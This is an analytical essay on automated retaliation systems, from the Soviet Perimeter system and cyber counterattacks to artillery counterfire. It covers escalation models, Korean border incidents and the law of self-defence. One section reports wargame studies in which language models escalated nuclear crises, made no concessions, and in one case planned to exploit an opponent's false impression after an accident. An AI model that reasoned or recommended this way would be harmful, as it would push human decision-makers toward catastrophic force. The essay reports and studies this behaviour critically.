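Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation is a poor way to make such a threat, because it is largely software and an adversary can't easily check what the software will do. They compare it to a driver who pulls off the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window, and so loses control without the other driver knowing.

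The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, so it could not have deterred the Americans by making retaliation look certain. Horowitz and colleagues note this apparent contradiction and report former Soviet officers' explanation that the system was meant to influence Soviet leaders, not American ones. The secrecy fits that explanation but is weak evidence of what Soviet officials intended, because they kept many things secret, including some that it would have made more sense to reveal.

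If nobody can call off an automatic retaliation system, nobody can stop it from retaliating by mistake. Suppose such a system halves the yearly chance of a deliberate attack, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It then prevents one war every 2,000 years on average, so it makes war more likely if it launches by mistake more often than that. No government could test a system for long enough to know whether its rate of mistaken launches is that low.

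Switching the system on only during crises greatly reduces the risk of a mistaken launch. If a system would launch by mistake once in every 100 years of continuous use, having it on for only two weeks in every ten years lowers the chance of a mistaken launch to about 1 in 26,000 per year. The real risk would be higher, because weapons accidents and communication failures are more likely in a crisis.

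Leaving duty officers in the chain makes the threat weaker and safer for the same reason, which is that they might refuse.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed an automated response system for the United States in the online magazine War on the Rocks. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles were shrinking the time between detecting an attack and being hit, so a president might not have time to decide. They suggested using artificial intelligence, with responses chosen beforehand, in a system that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". They made the case again in 2024.

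Luke O'Brien replied in the same magazine in September 2019 that the idea should be dropped. That month Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, also said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hesitate to use AI, although he supported it almost everywhere else.

One objection to automatic retaliation is that the United States already has a better answer to a surprise attack. Its missile submarines at sea are very hard to find, so they could retaliate even if the president had no time to decide before the bombs landed. An attack could kill or cut off the people with authority to give the order, but a government can guard against that by naming successors and building backup communications. Since 1968 the American military has had a system that can still transmit a launch order after the command centres are destroyed, but a person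 has to start it.

Such software also has very little to learn from. Nobody has ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear power, so there are no records of what the preparations would look like. Horowitz and colleagues think machine learning could at best detect that something was unusual. In the early 1980s the KGB ran a computer program called VRYAN, which compared American and Soviet strength and was supposed to indicate when the Soviet leadership needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that matched what their leaders already feared, and the program's output then reinforced the fear.

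Lowther and McGiffin's proposal also differs from Perimeter, despite the shared nickname, in the evidence it would act on. Perimeter reportedly waited for explosions and then for a further period of silence. A system built to keep up with fast missiles would have to act on warnings, the kind of evidence that was wrong in 1983. It would reduce the time a president needed only by deciding for him before anyone knew whether the attack was real.

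### Which governments might accept the risk

Horowitz and colleagues expect governments to accept riskier automation when they fear losing their second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that trusts its submarines to survive could still retaliate after missing a warning, but one that thinks a surprise attack could disarm it may worry more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false one. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials have this worry, and that China is investing in decision-support software partly for that reason.

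The argument is plausible, but it rests on few cases, and the best one is Perimeter, whose degree of automation is still disputed. The argument also implies that the governments most tempted to automate would have the least time to correct a mistake. Their *s* in the earlier formula is low, so they would already be inclined to launch on weaker evidence.

Such a government has other ways to make retaliation more certain. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, Russia can raise its readiness by dispersing mobile missiles, sending submarines out of port and activating reserve command centres. None of these steps automates a decision, but an adversary can see them and may take them for preparations to attack.

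### Official promises of human control

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. The U.S. government repeated the policy in October 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024). In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

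Governments have been less willing to turn these statements into wider commitments. The Arms Control Association counts the U.S. Political Declaration on military artificial intelligence among the statements. The first version, from February 2023, included human control of nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries endorsed from November 2023 left it out. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly, without the support of the United States or Russia, called for human control over nuclear weapons that use artificial intelligence in their command systems. As of late 2026, no nuclear-armed state appears to have accepted a binding, verifiable commitment.

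The wording would probably also permit the version of Perimeter with duty officers in a bunker, since a person launches the rockets. It would probably permit giving a president five minutes to approve a warning system's recommendation, too. The Arms Control Association therefore wants governments to keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise a launch, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. This would slow a response slightly, but would prevent a software error in the warning system from passing straight into the launch system.

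### MonsterMind

Cyberattacks can do damage within seconds, which makes the case for an automatic reply seem stronger. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the U.S. National Security Agency, claimed in a 2014 interview with WIRED that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind. He said it would search internet traffic for signs of foreign attacks and block those attacks, and could also strike back without human involvement.

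The claim rests on Snowden's word. The NSA declined to comment, and no document describing MonsterMind appears to have been published. It is not known whether the agency finished the program or whether striking back was ever more than a plan.

Much more is known about giving people permission in advance than about automatic retaliation. In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if there was no time to reach him. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time*, compare such advance delegation in nuclear and cyber conflict, and name speed as one reason policymakers considered it for nuclear war. A secret 2012 presidential directive, which Snowden leaked, generally required the president's approval for cyber operations with serious consequences, but allowed senior officials, not software, to act without it in some emergencies.

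Machines can carry out the technical steps of cyber retaliation. In a 2016 DARPA contest, seven computer systems found flaws in software, repaired their own copies and attacked their opponents' copies without human help. The network was isolated, and every machine they could attack was part of the contest.

### How an automatic cyber counterattack would work

Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, write that, to their knowledge, most cyber defences only protect their own systems, for example by blocking traffic or disconnecting from the network. A system that struck back would first have to recognise the attack by matching it to a known pattern or detecting unusual traffic. It would then have to judge how serious the attack was, trace it to a computer and choose a lawful and proportionate response. Finally, it would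 have to break into that computer or overload it, which usually requires a weakness that somebody has found in advance.

Recognising an attack is probably the easiest of these tasks, because software can learn from many earlier examples. Tracing an attack to its source is much harder. Every packet of internet data carries a source address, but an attacker can make that address misleading in two ways.

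A flood attack overloads a computer with traffic. The attacker does not need a reply, so he can put a false source address on each packet. He can also send requests to thousands of ordinary servers with the victim's address as the source, so that their replies flood the victim. A system that struck back at the apparent source would then be attacking servers that were working normally.

An attacker who wants to steal or alter data usually needs replies from the target computer, so he has to use a real address. But he can first take over a computer in another country and work through it. The victim sees that computer's address, and investigators have to examine the computer to find the one before it. If they have an 80 per cent chance of tracing each link correctly and the attacker has used three computers, the chance of reaching the right source is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. Tracing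 each link may also take days and require a foreign government's help, so an automatic counterattack would normally hit the last computer in the chain.

Snowden gave the example of someone in China making an attack appear to come from Russia, so that the American reply hits a Russian hospital. Deeks and colleagues describe how an attacker could do this to start a war between two other countries. He would launch the attack from computers that one of them depends on, such as those that run its power supply, so that the other's counterattack does serious harm there. He could add forged recordings and false messages to make the victim's software rate the threat higher. This resembles a militia shelling one army from another's territory, except that the cyber attacker doesn't have to be near the place he wants to blame.

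Blocking a cyberattack does not require knowing who launched it. If it works, it gives people time to investigate, as intercepting a rocket does. A counterattack helps only when blocking fails and the targeted computer is essential to the attack. An attacker who has taken over a thousand computers can replace one in seconds. Many intruders stay hidden for months, and in those cases there is no reason to retaliate within seconds of finding them.

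A counterattack can also leave less time to decide, because the other country may respond, possibly with automatic systems of its own. Deeks and colleagues warn that two countries could be in an armed conflict before either knew it. They recommend limiting what the software may do and having it alert people under certain conditions. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which they cite, did not cover cyber systems.

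### What artillery has in common with Perimeter

Perimeter could give leaders time only if enough missiles survived an attack, the trigger was slow enough for people to recognize a false alarm, and people in the launch chain could still refuse. Launch on warning lacks the slow trigger. An automatic cyber counterattack, as Snowden described it, lacks both the slow trigger and people who could refuse.

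Most armies already have artillery that can survive an attack. A single enemy salvo rarely destroys more than a small part of it, so the commander can wait without losing the ability to reply, and an automatic reply adds little assurance. A small base with only two mortars is closer to the Soviet position, because one accurate salvo could destroy both.

Reactive counterfire can hardly wait long before firing. Even Perimeter's shortest reported delay, 15 minutes, would let any crew that leaves within five minutes escape. The army could require several incoming shells before the system replied, which would help against a single false location or provocative shot, but each extra minute would let more guns get away. An artillery commander who waits may lose the target but can still retaliate, a much smaller loss than losing the ability to retaliate in a nuclear conflict. On a quiet border, losing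 the target would usually be an acceptable risk.

Artillery units can keep people in the decision to fire. Unlike the officers in Perimeter's bunker, those people could normally still reach headquarters, but they would have only seconds or minutes to act on what they learned.

The closest artillery equivalent to what Yarynich described would be a system that lets a commander hold fire without losing the chance to reply later. Radars could record every firing point, and drones could follow each gun to its hiding place. A commander who knew the gun would still be within reach in an hour would have less reason to fire now. British gunners did something similar in the Second World War when they recorded enemy batteries and left them alone until an offensive. Following a gun is difficult when the enemy is jamming radios and shooting down drones, but where it works, the commander has more time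 to decide than automatic return fire allows.

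## How automatic responses can escalate a conflict

Holding fire leaves the enemy a chance to stop, or to explain that a shot was a mistake. An automatic response takes that chance away and gives the enemy a new attack to respond to. If each side's response is heavier than the one before, or hits something more important, the conflict escalates.

### Accidents and misjudged limits

Horowitz and colleagues describe two ways in which a state can escalate without wanting to. Accidental escalation comes from an unintended act, caused by something like a malfunction or human error. Inadvertent escalation comes from a deliberate act that crosses a line the state did not know the adversary had drawn.

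Automatic counter-battery fire can escalate a conflict accidentally or inadvertently. If a radar mistakes an aircraft for a shell and a battery fires at a hillside across the border, any escalation that follows is accidental, because nobody intended an attack. Escalation is inadvertent when the army intends the attack but not the enemy's reaction to it. For example, a battery might hit a real mortar beside one of the enemy's missile-warning radars, and the enemy might conclude that the army is trying to blind it before a larger attack.

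Better sensors and more testing reduce accidents but do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because in those cases the machine has worked as its designers intended. To prevent it, whoever writes the response rule has to know which acts the adversary would find intolerable, and governments often keep those limits vague on purpose.

An automatic reply is neither clearly deliberate nor clearly accidental, because the government chose the rule but nobody chose the particular shot. If a militia fires a mortar from enemy territory to provoke a response, the system will fire back as its rule requires. The officers who wrote the rule may call the result an accident, while the people under fire will probably think somebody ordered it.

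### Two fast systems facing each other

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer argue that competition over speed will push armies to take people out of the decision to fire. A remotely controlled weapon can't fire until its operator has decided and the signal has arrived, so an opponent whose weapons fire without an operator has an advantage. They quote Robert Work, who said in 2016 that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines, and would then have to decide how to compete.

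Altmann and Sauer imagine a crisis in which two opposing swarms of small armed drones are close together. Each swarm's software has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, because drones that wait may not survive. The software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a sudden turn by the other swarm for the start of an attack. Armies could not rehearse such an encounter, since neither side would show the other its software. Altmann and Sauer also mention existing systems that automatically target the source of incoming fire, which they think blur the line between defensive and offensive weapons.

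In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon by responding automatically to each other's prices. Michael Eisen, the biologist who noticed, worked out that one program set its price at about 0.998 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27, even though one seller kept slightly undercutting the other.

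In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down sharply within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. An exchange can do this because every trader has accepted its rules, but no authority can pause a fight between two states, so Altmann and Sauer think people have to act as the circuit breaker. During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, including one from a training tape that somebody had loaded by mistake. People had time to intervene because the weapons would have taken between ten minutes and several hours to arrive.

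Pricing software is a weak guide to how armies behave, though. A seller can raise a price at no cost, but a battery runs out of ammunition and its crew can tell when it is under fire. Altmann and Sauer also accept that their mechanism requires an adversary that also has autonomous weapons, so it would not arise against a militia with a few mortars. Artillery is also slower than a swarm, because a shell may take a minute to land. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses the common term for the feared rapid escalation, "flash wars". These seem most realistic between weapons that can detect and hit each other at close range.

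### Sonar, jamming, warning shots and missiles

A hypothetical case from the legal literature shows how an exchange could escalate even if no machine malfunctions. Countries A and B both send armed underwater drones on patrol, and the drones meet just outside A's territorial sea. Each country has tested its drones in conditions it thought realistic, but neither expected them to meet another unmanned system.

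| Step | What happens | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's drones move closer and use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound | Gather information about other vessels |
| 2 | B's drones jam the sonar with noise | Jam any adversary's active sonar |
| 3 | A's drones fire warning shots near the source of the noise | Treat jamming as hostile |
| 4 | B's drones fire missiles and sink A's | Defend against anything that shoots in their direction |

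Each country's designers could defend their own rules. B's designers meant jamming as protection, but A's rule treats it as a hostile act. A's warning shots then fail because B's rule makes no exception for a deliberate miss. A warning works only if the other side understands that the shots missed on purpose.

This is inadvertent escalation, and changing any one of the last three rules could have prevented the sinking. B's drones could have moved away instead of jamming, or A's could have reported the jamming and waited for orders. Testing the drones against a mock opponent might have revealed the problem, as long as the people who programmed the opponent had not seen the drones' rules. But such testing can't cover everything, because if each side's drones can do ten different things, there are 10,000 possible sequences of four moves.

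*Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) quotes another invented scenario, from the *New York Times*'s At War blog, in which soldiers accompany the machines. Estonian and Russian border patrols approach each other in the snow, each with a tracked robot that carries a machine gun. An Estonian soldier trips and his rifle goes off. The Russian robot records the shots and classifies them as an attack, and in less than a second both robots fire on the opposing soldiers, leaving a dozen people dead or injured.

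This exchange starts when a soldier fires his rifle by accident. The Russian robot detects the gunfire correctly, but its rule treats gunfire as an attack. A stricter rule might require the robot to detect the crack of a passing bullet as well as the muzzle blast. That would probably have prevented the response if the soldier had fired into the ground, but not if his rifle had happened to point at the Russians. No supervisor could have intervened within a second, so the only protection was the rules the designers had written beforehand.

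Deeks uses the scenario to ask whether autonomous systems could lead states into armed conflict. Designers can use both invented cases to look for the step at which a different rule would have ended the exchange, but neither case can show how likely such a conflict is.

### How far one false alarm can spread

A simple model shows what determines the size of such an exchange. Let R be the average number of return salvos that each salvo triggers. A false alarm causes one battery to fire once. On average the other side answers with R salvos, which bring R × R in reply, and so on. The average total is

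1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

The formula works only when R is below 1.

| R | Average number of salvos after one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No finite limit |

When R is above 1, the time each round takes matters a great deal. At R = 1.5, the total passes 100 in ten rounds. That takes about half an hour at three minutes a round, as in the slower artillery response in the earlier examples, and less than two minutes at ten seconds a round. An officer who needs five minutes to reach a senior commander would get through after two or three salvos in the slow exchange, but well after the total had passed 100 in the fast one.

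Single incidents can differ greatly from the average. Suppose the number of replies to each salvo follows a Poisson distribution with mean R. At R = 0.9, about 41 per cent of false alarms would end with the first salvo, while a few would lead to dozens more. Even at R = 1.5, about 42 per cent of exchanges would end without anyone intervening. Several exchanges on a border could therefore end on their own even if the next one could keep escalating.

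R is also constant in the model. In practice, R falls when crews run out of shells or leaders intervene, and fear of losing the remaining guns could raise it. "No finite limit" therefore means only that the exchange continues until something outside the model stops it.

### Caps, delays and smaller replies

A cap limits how many salvos a system may fire before a person has to renew its permission. If both sides set the cap at three, a false alarm can cause at most six automatic salvos, whatever R is. A cap on one side also limits the exchange if the other side fires only in reply. At R = 1.5, three salvos from the capped side would draw 4.5 in return on average, and the exchange would then end.

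According to Breaking Defense, experts in a wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for drones and unmanned ships even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. A cap on automatic fire has a drawback, because an enemy who learns that the cap is three can fire a fourth time without drawing an automatic reply.

A delay before each reply gives people time to change R, for example by telephoning the other side, but does not change R by itself. Suppose people need 20 minutes to change R, and it is 1.5 until then.

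| Time per round | Rounds fired in the first 20 minutes | Average number of salvos |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 120 | More than 100 within two minutes, until the ammunition runs out |
| 3 minutes | 7 | 32 |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 2.5 |

If each round of fire took ten minutes, the exchange would stay very small, but most of the enemy guns that fired would have left before the army fired back. An army can hit more of them by making the telephone call faster. Confidence-building measures like those CNAS (2024) proposes for American and Chinese uncrewed systems might help speed up the call.

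One side can keep an exchange from escalating by making smaller replies, without the other side's agreement. Suppose side B answers each of A's salvos with 1.5 on average, and A answers each of B's with *a*. The exchange dies out if 1.5 × *a* is less than 1, which means *a* must be below two-thirds. If *a* is 0.5, a false alarm on A's side leads to ten salvos on average. The cheaper bookseller could have stopped the price of the biology textbook from rising in the same way, by setting its own price below 0.79 times its rival's instead of at 0.998 times.

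Side A could reach 0.5 by leaving half of B's salvos unanswered. It could also answer every salvo with fewer shells, as long as B's response depended on how many landed.

### Tit-for-tat with mistakes

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied a closely related problem in game theory. He ran computer tournaments of a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or, in effect, attack. The winning program, tit-for-tat, began by cooperating and then copied the other player's last move, so it never attacked first but retaliated immediately when attacked.

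Two tit-for-tat players stay at peace until one makes a mistake. If A attacks by accident, B retaliates on the next turn, A answers on the turn after that, and the feud continues because each player is only replying to the last attack. In the salvo model's terms, R is exactly 1. Another mistake may end the feud, or it may leave both players attacking on every turn. With rare random mistakes, each player attacks about half the time in the long run.

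The usual remedy is to forgive some attacks at random. If both players let one attack in ten pass, R falls to 0.9 and a single mistake leads to ten attacks on average. If they let one in three pass, the average falls to three. But with the payoffs in Axelrod's tournament, a player who forgave more than a third of attacks would make an occasional deliberate attack profitable for the other side.

Another remedy is contrition. A player who knows that its own attack was a mistake accepts one act of retaliation without answering it, and the exchange ends after two attacks. This works only if the player knows about the mistake. An army that fired because its radar reported a shell that did not exist may go on believing that the other side attacked first.

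Every attack in the tournament did the same damage, but real attacks vary, so an army can choose which ones to let pass. It could ignore a single shell that hurt nobody and answer a volley that hit a base. An enemy who worked out this rule could fire single shells without drawing return fire, so commanders might want to answer some of them at random.

### Two exchanges of fire in Korea

On 23 November 2010, South Korean marines held a live-fire exercise on Yeonpyeong, an island near the disputed sea border with North Korea. North Korean artillery then shelled the island. The marines' radar failed to locate the guns that fired the first barrage, so after 13 minutes the marines shelled positions they already knew about. By South Korea's count, the North fired about 150 shells, the South replied with 50, the North fired another 20, and the South fired another 30. The shooting lasted a little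 over an hour and killed two marines and two civilians.

The South first replied with a third as many shells as the North had fired, and the North's next barrage was smaller still. The South's last reply used one and a half times as many shells as that barrage, but the North did not fire back.

The greater risk came afterwards, when South Korea considered a larger response. Robert Gates, then the U.S. defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that South Korea's original plans involved both aircraft and artillery, and that American officials thought them disproportionate. He, President Barack Obama and others spent days on the phone with their South Korean counterparts. Four weeks later the marines repeated the exercise. North Korea had threatened to hit back harder than before, but it did not fire.

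South Korea's new defence minister, Kim Kwan-jin, then told front-line troops to act first and report afterwards. Later plans called for striking the guns that had fired and also the units supporting and commanding them. People still made the decision to fire, under authority delegated in advance, and their replies were not always fast. In August 2015 South Korean artillery took about an hour to answer North Korean fire across the land border.

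On the morning of 3 May 2020, four heavy machine-gun bullets from a North Korean guard post hit a South Korean post in the Demilitarized Zone, the strip of land between the two countries. The South Koreans found the bullet marks and tried to shoot back with a remotely controlled machine gun, but its firing pin was broken. They opened fire with another gun 32 minutes after the North's shots and fired about 30 rounds in all. North Korea did not respond. The United Nations Command, which supervises the armistice, found that both sides had broken it but could not determine whether the North's shots were deliberate. South Korean officials thought they were probably an accident.

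An automatic gun would have fired back within seconds. That might not have changed the outcome, since the North ignored the later reply, which used more than seven times as many rounds. But the soldiers in the North Korean post would have come under fire before they had time to report a mistake.

These incidents show that people can end an exchange even when they are angry and have orders to respond firmly, but not that two automatic systems would have escalated. R is also harder to measure than it appears in the model, because neither side's decision depended only on the number of shells or bullets.

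### Wargames with human players

Researchers use wargames because there is no public record of two automatic systems fighting each other. RAND, an American research organisation, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players commanded forces that included autonomous weapons, and the weapons' speed led to inadvertent escalation.

To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had. As in the game of chicken, this works only if the other side notices. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. A pilot who sees a ship turn away may guess that its captain wants to back down, but software will take the turn into account only if a designer thought of it or a similar case appeared in its training.

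RAND calls the wargame study exploratory. A wargame can reveal a route to escalation that planners had missed, and this one suggests that players may use autonomy settings as threats. It is weak evidence of how often escalation would occur, because the designers decided how the imaginary weapons behaved.

### Wargames with language models

Other experiments use language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, to play the leaders. None of these experiments tests a weapon that returns fire, but they are relevant because armed forces have begun to use such models in planning, and a model that tends to recommend escalation could influence the person who decides.

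*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early experiment with five models. In each simulation a model played eight countries for 14 days and chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. All five were prone to sudden escalation, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted it.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, both sides chose an action without seeing the other's. The simulation sometimes replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident. This happened in 86 per cent of the games.

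The models reduced their level of force after only 25 per cent of their opponents' 268 threats or attacks involving nuclear weapons. Eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them.

The models did not express regret after accidents either. After one, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote that its opponent now probably thought it more reckless than it was, and that it would use this impression to secure its territorial gains. Two models accounted for three of the tournament's all-out nuclear attacks. Gemini chose one deliberately. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out attacks. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these two attacks as GPT-5.2's own choices, but the main results attribute them to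 the accident rule.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This could matter for automatic response, which also leaves little time. But the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, and Payne cautions that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

Every game also had a winner, which may have rewarded aggression, and no humans played for comparison. According to Payne, an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that did include people found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

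A larger test suggests caution about all such results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Threats made up nearly all of the 23 per cent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three models chose them more often when the question mentioned both a nuclear strike and a risk to the state's survival.

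Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the possible answers in random order. The models answered only 43 per cent of the escalation questions the same way all five times. One run of a wargame is therefore poor evidence of what a model would do in the next, and even Payne's 21 games are a small sample. The makers of several of these models have since released newer ones, which may behave differently.

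Automatic return fire that follows fixed rules does not have this problem, because the same radar report always produces the same response.

### Why many incidents stop early

Horowitz and colleagues note that accidents have often raised tension between countries but have not led to escalation. They add that nuclear-armed states have spent heavily on preventing unintended escalation, so the record may partly reflect those efforts.

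On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, where it crashed without killing anyone. The missile spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace, and India publicly explained the accident two days later. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. A system set to strike the launch site automatically would have fired long before India explained the accident.

Few past accidents have led to escalation, but in almost all of them people decided how to respond, so they provide little evidence about machines that respond without human approval. The record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 20 accidents each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing escalation, there would still be a 36 per cent chance that none of them did.

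Leaders may also be able to stop after a first automatic exchange, particularly if nobody has died. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump approved strikes in response but called them off, saying they might have killed 150 people and would have been out of proportion to the loss of a drone. In the underwater scenario, A's leaders would have a similar reason to accept the loss. They would find it much harder to do so after the border shooting, with a dozen casualties on both sides.

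Researchers at RAND working for the U.S. Air Force found that individual technologies usually enable failures of deterrence without being the main cause, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen existing problems. On this view, automatic return fire would be most dangerous between states that already expected an attack and had few ways to talk to each other.

Automatic replies could also deter attacks, since an enemy who is certain that shells will come back within two minutes may decide not to fire. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which automation appeared to make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control. The effect is less clear for artillery, because armies under fire usually shoot back anyway and the threat is already easy to believe.

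An automatic system can deter attacks and still increase the total number of salvos, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there are ten deliberate attacks a year on a border when people decide on the response, and each salvo provokes an average of 0.5 further salvos (R = 0.5). That makes 20 salvos a year. An automatic system then deters six of the attacks but adds two false alarms, which leaves six events that can start an exchange. If R stays at 0.5, the total falls to 12 salvos, but if faster replies raise R to 0.9, it rises to 60. The automatic system reduces the total only if R stays below 0.7.

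An army might therefore try to make its automatic reply certain but small. Whether a small reply would still deter six attacks out of ten depends on whether the enemy fears the certainty of a reply more than its size.

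## Legal and policy limits on automatic return fire

Return fire can be illegal even when it is too small to escalate a conflict. The law of armed conflict regulates how the parties fight, and during a war it applies to every return strike. The law on the resort to force determines when a state may use force against another. A battery that returns fire across a border in peacetime must comply with both, because its shot is a use of force and may begin an armed conflict.

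"Proportionality" has different legal meanings in self-defence and in armed conflict. In self-defence, a response is proportionate if it uses no more force than the state needs to end the attack. In armed conflict, an attacker has to weigh the civilian harm it expects against the military advantage it hopes to gain. Neither test limits an army to firing back the same number of shells.

### Return fire outside a war

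The UN Charter bans the use of force between states but preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Force used in self-defence must be necessary, meaning nothing milder would stop the attack, and proportionate to the aim of stopping it. Most lawyers add immediacy, meaning the response must follow the attack reasonably soon.

The legal requirement that self-defence be immediate does little to support automatic fire, because it has never required a response within seconds. British troops landed on the Falkland Islands seven weeks after Argentina invaded in April 1982, and lawyers generally accept that the delay did not weaken Britain's claim to self-defence. The requirement that force be necessary may even count against a fast reply. If interceptors have destroyed the only incoming rocket, a government will struggle to explain why it had to hit the launcher before investigating.

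In the 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice distinguished an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident". Under that distinction, one shell that lands in an empty field may not justify any return fire. The United States has long claimed a right to defend itself against any unlawful use of force, however small, so a policy of firing back at every detection would be easier to defend under American doctrine than before the court.

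The court also expects proof of who fired. In October 1987 a missile struck the *Sea Isle City*, a U.S.-flagged tanker, near Kuwait. Three days later the U.S. Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf. In 2003 the court put the burden of proof on the United States and found the evidence insufficient to show that Iran had fired the missile. The judges were also not satisfied that attacking the platforms had been necessary, and they treated necessity as an objective test that leaves no room for a government's discretion. A government that automates return fire should therefore keep its radar tracks as evidence, although they would show only where a shot came from, not who fired it.

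Fire from a militia raises a further problem because the return fire lands in a country whose government may not have ordered the attack. The United States and several other countries claim a right to strike if that government is unwilling or unable to stop the militia. Others reject this claim. Even under the American view, someone must judge whether the government is unwilling or unable to act, and radar provides no information about that.

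### Punishment and reprisals

Self-defence is meant to stop an attack or prevent the next one. If a mortar crew has fired one bomb and left, and nobody expects another, shelling the firing point protects no one. In 1964 the UN Security Council condemned reprisals after British aircraft attacked a fort at Harib in Yemen. Britain called the attack self-defence, which is how governments usually justify such attacks. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that states must refrain from reprisals involving the use of force.

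The line is hard to draw when attacks come in a series, since striking a launcher after one attack may well prevent the next. But a machine that has detected one shot can't determine whether it is part of a series, so its designers would have to assume that it is. On a quiet border, that assumption would often be wrong.

During a war, a commander's motive matters much less. An officer who is furious about a bombardment may shell an enemy ammunition store, because the store is a lawful target regardless of the motive. A wartime reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act, such as using a banned weapon to make the enemy stop using one. It is lawful only if it answers a serious violation, comes after other measures have failed, stays in proportion to the violation and stops once the enemy complies. The decision also belongs at a high level of government.

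Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions, bans reprisals against civilians. The United States has not joined it, and Britain joined with a reservation that allows such reprisals only after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. An automatic battery could not meet these conditions, so a return-fire rule may include only targets that the army could lawfully attack without provocation.

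### What a radar location proves

Under the principle of distinction, armies may attack military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. Ezekannagha applies the Pentagon's Law of War Manual to counterfire in the second part of her Lieber Institute analysis and concludes that enemy artillery is always a military objective. She adds that a gun's movement may raise doubts about whether its last known location is still a valid target when the return fire lands.

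A battery that shells an empty firing point has not necessarily broken the law, because commanders have to judge in good faith on the information they have at the time. That includes known uncertainties. If experience shows that half of the guns have left by the time return fire arrives, the expected advantage of each strike is about half what it would be against a gun that was certain to be there, but the expected harm to a family living nearby is the same.

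The law sets no fixed distance by which artillery may miss. In 2011 judges at the ICTY convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly because many shells fired at the town of Knin in 1995 had landed more than 200 metres from anything the judges considered a lawful target. The appeal judges found no basis for the 200-metre standard and overturned the conviction in 2012. An army therefore can't treat any particular location error as automatically acceptable, because a 100-metre error may be harmless in a desert but make the same fire indiscriminate in a town.

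Attackers must also take feasible precautions. The manual's examples include checking a location against a list of protected sites, looking at the target with a drone and reviewing approved targets when circumstances change. Software can check the list instantly, but a drone needs time to reach the location unless one is already overhead. If new information shows that the target is civilian, the army must stop the attack, which for ordinary artillery means not firing the next round.

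Hospitals are also protected by a warning requirement. Even when fighters misuse a hospital, the other side normally has to warn them and give them reasonable time to stop before it attacks. The American manual makes an exception for troops under heavy fire from a hospital, who may shoot back at once. The crew of the mortar truck at Koševo Hospital in Sarajevo fired a few bombs and left, so a battery that replied automatically would have had to rely on this exception without knowing whether the fire was heavy, or even that it came from a hospital.

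An enemy who fires from beside a school may be breaking the law, but the side returning fire still has its own duties towards the people inside.

### How little time changes the duty

Reactive counterfire leaves only minutes for precautions, and Ezekannagha argues that the law allows for this. It requires whatever precautions are feasible in the circumstances and sets no minimum list of checks. An officer returning fire at a gun that is about to move may rely on incomplete information, provided they make the judgement in good faith. Officers must take more precautions when planning a proactive strike, because they have more time.

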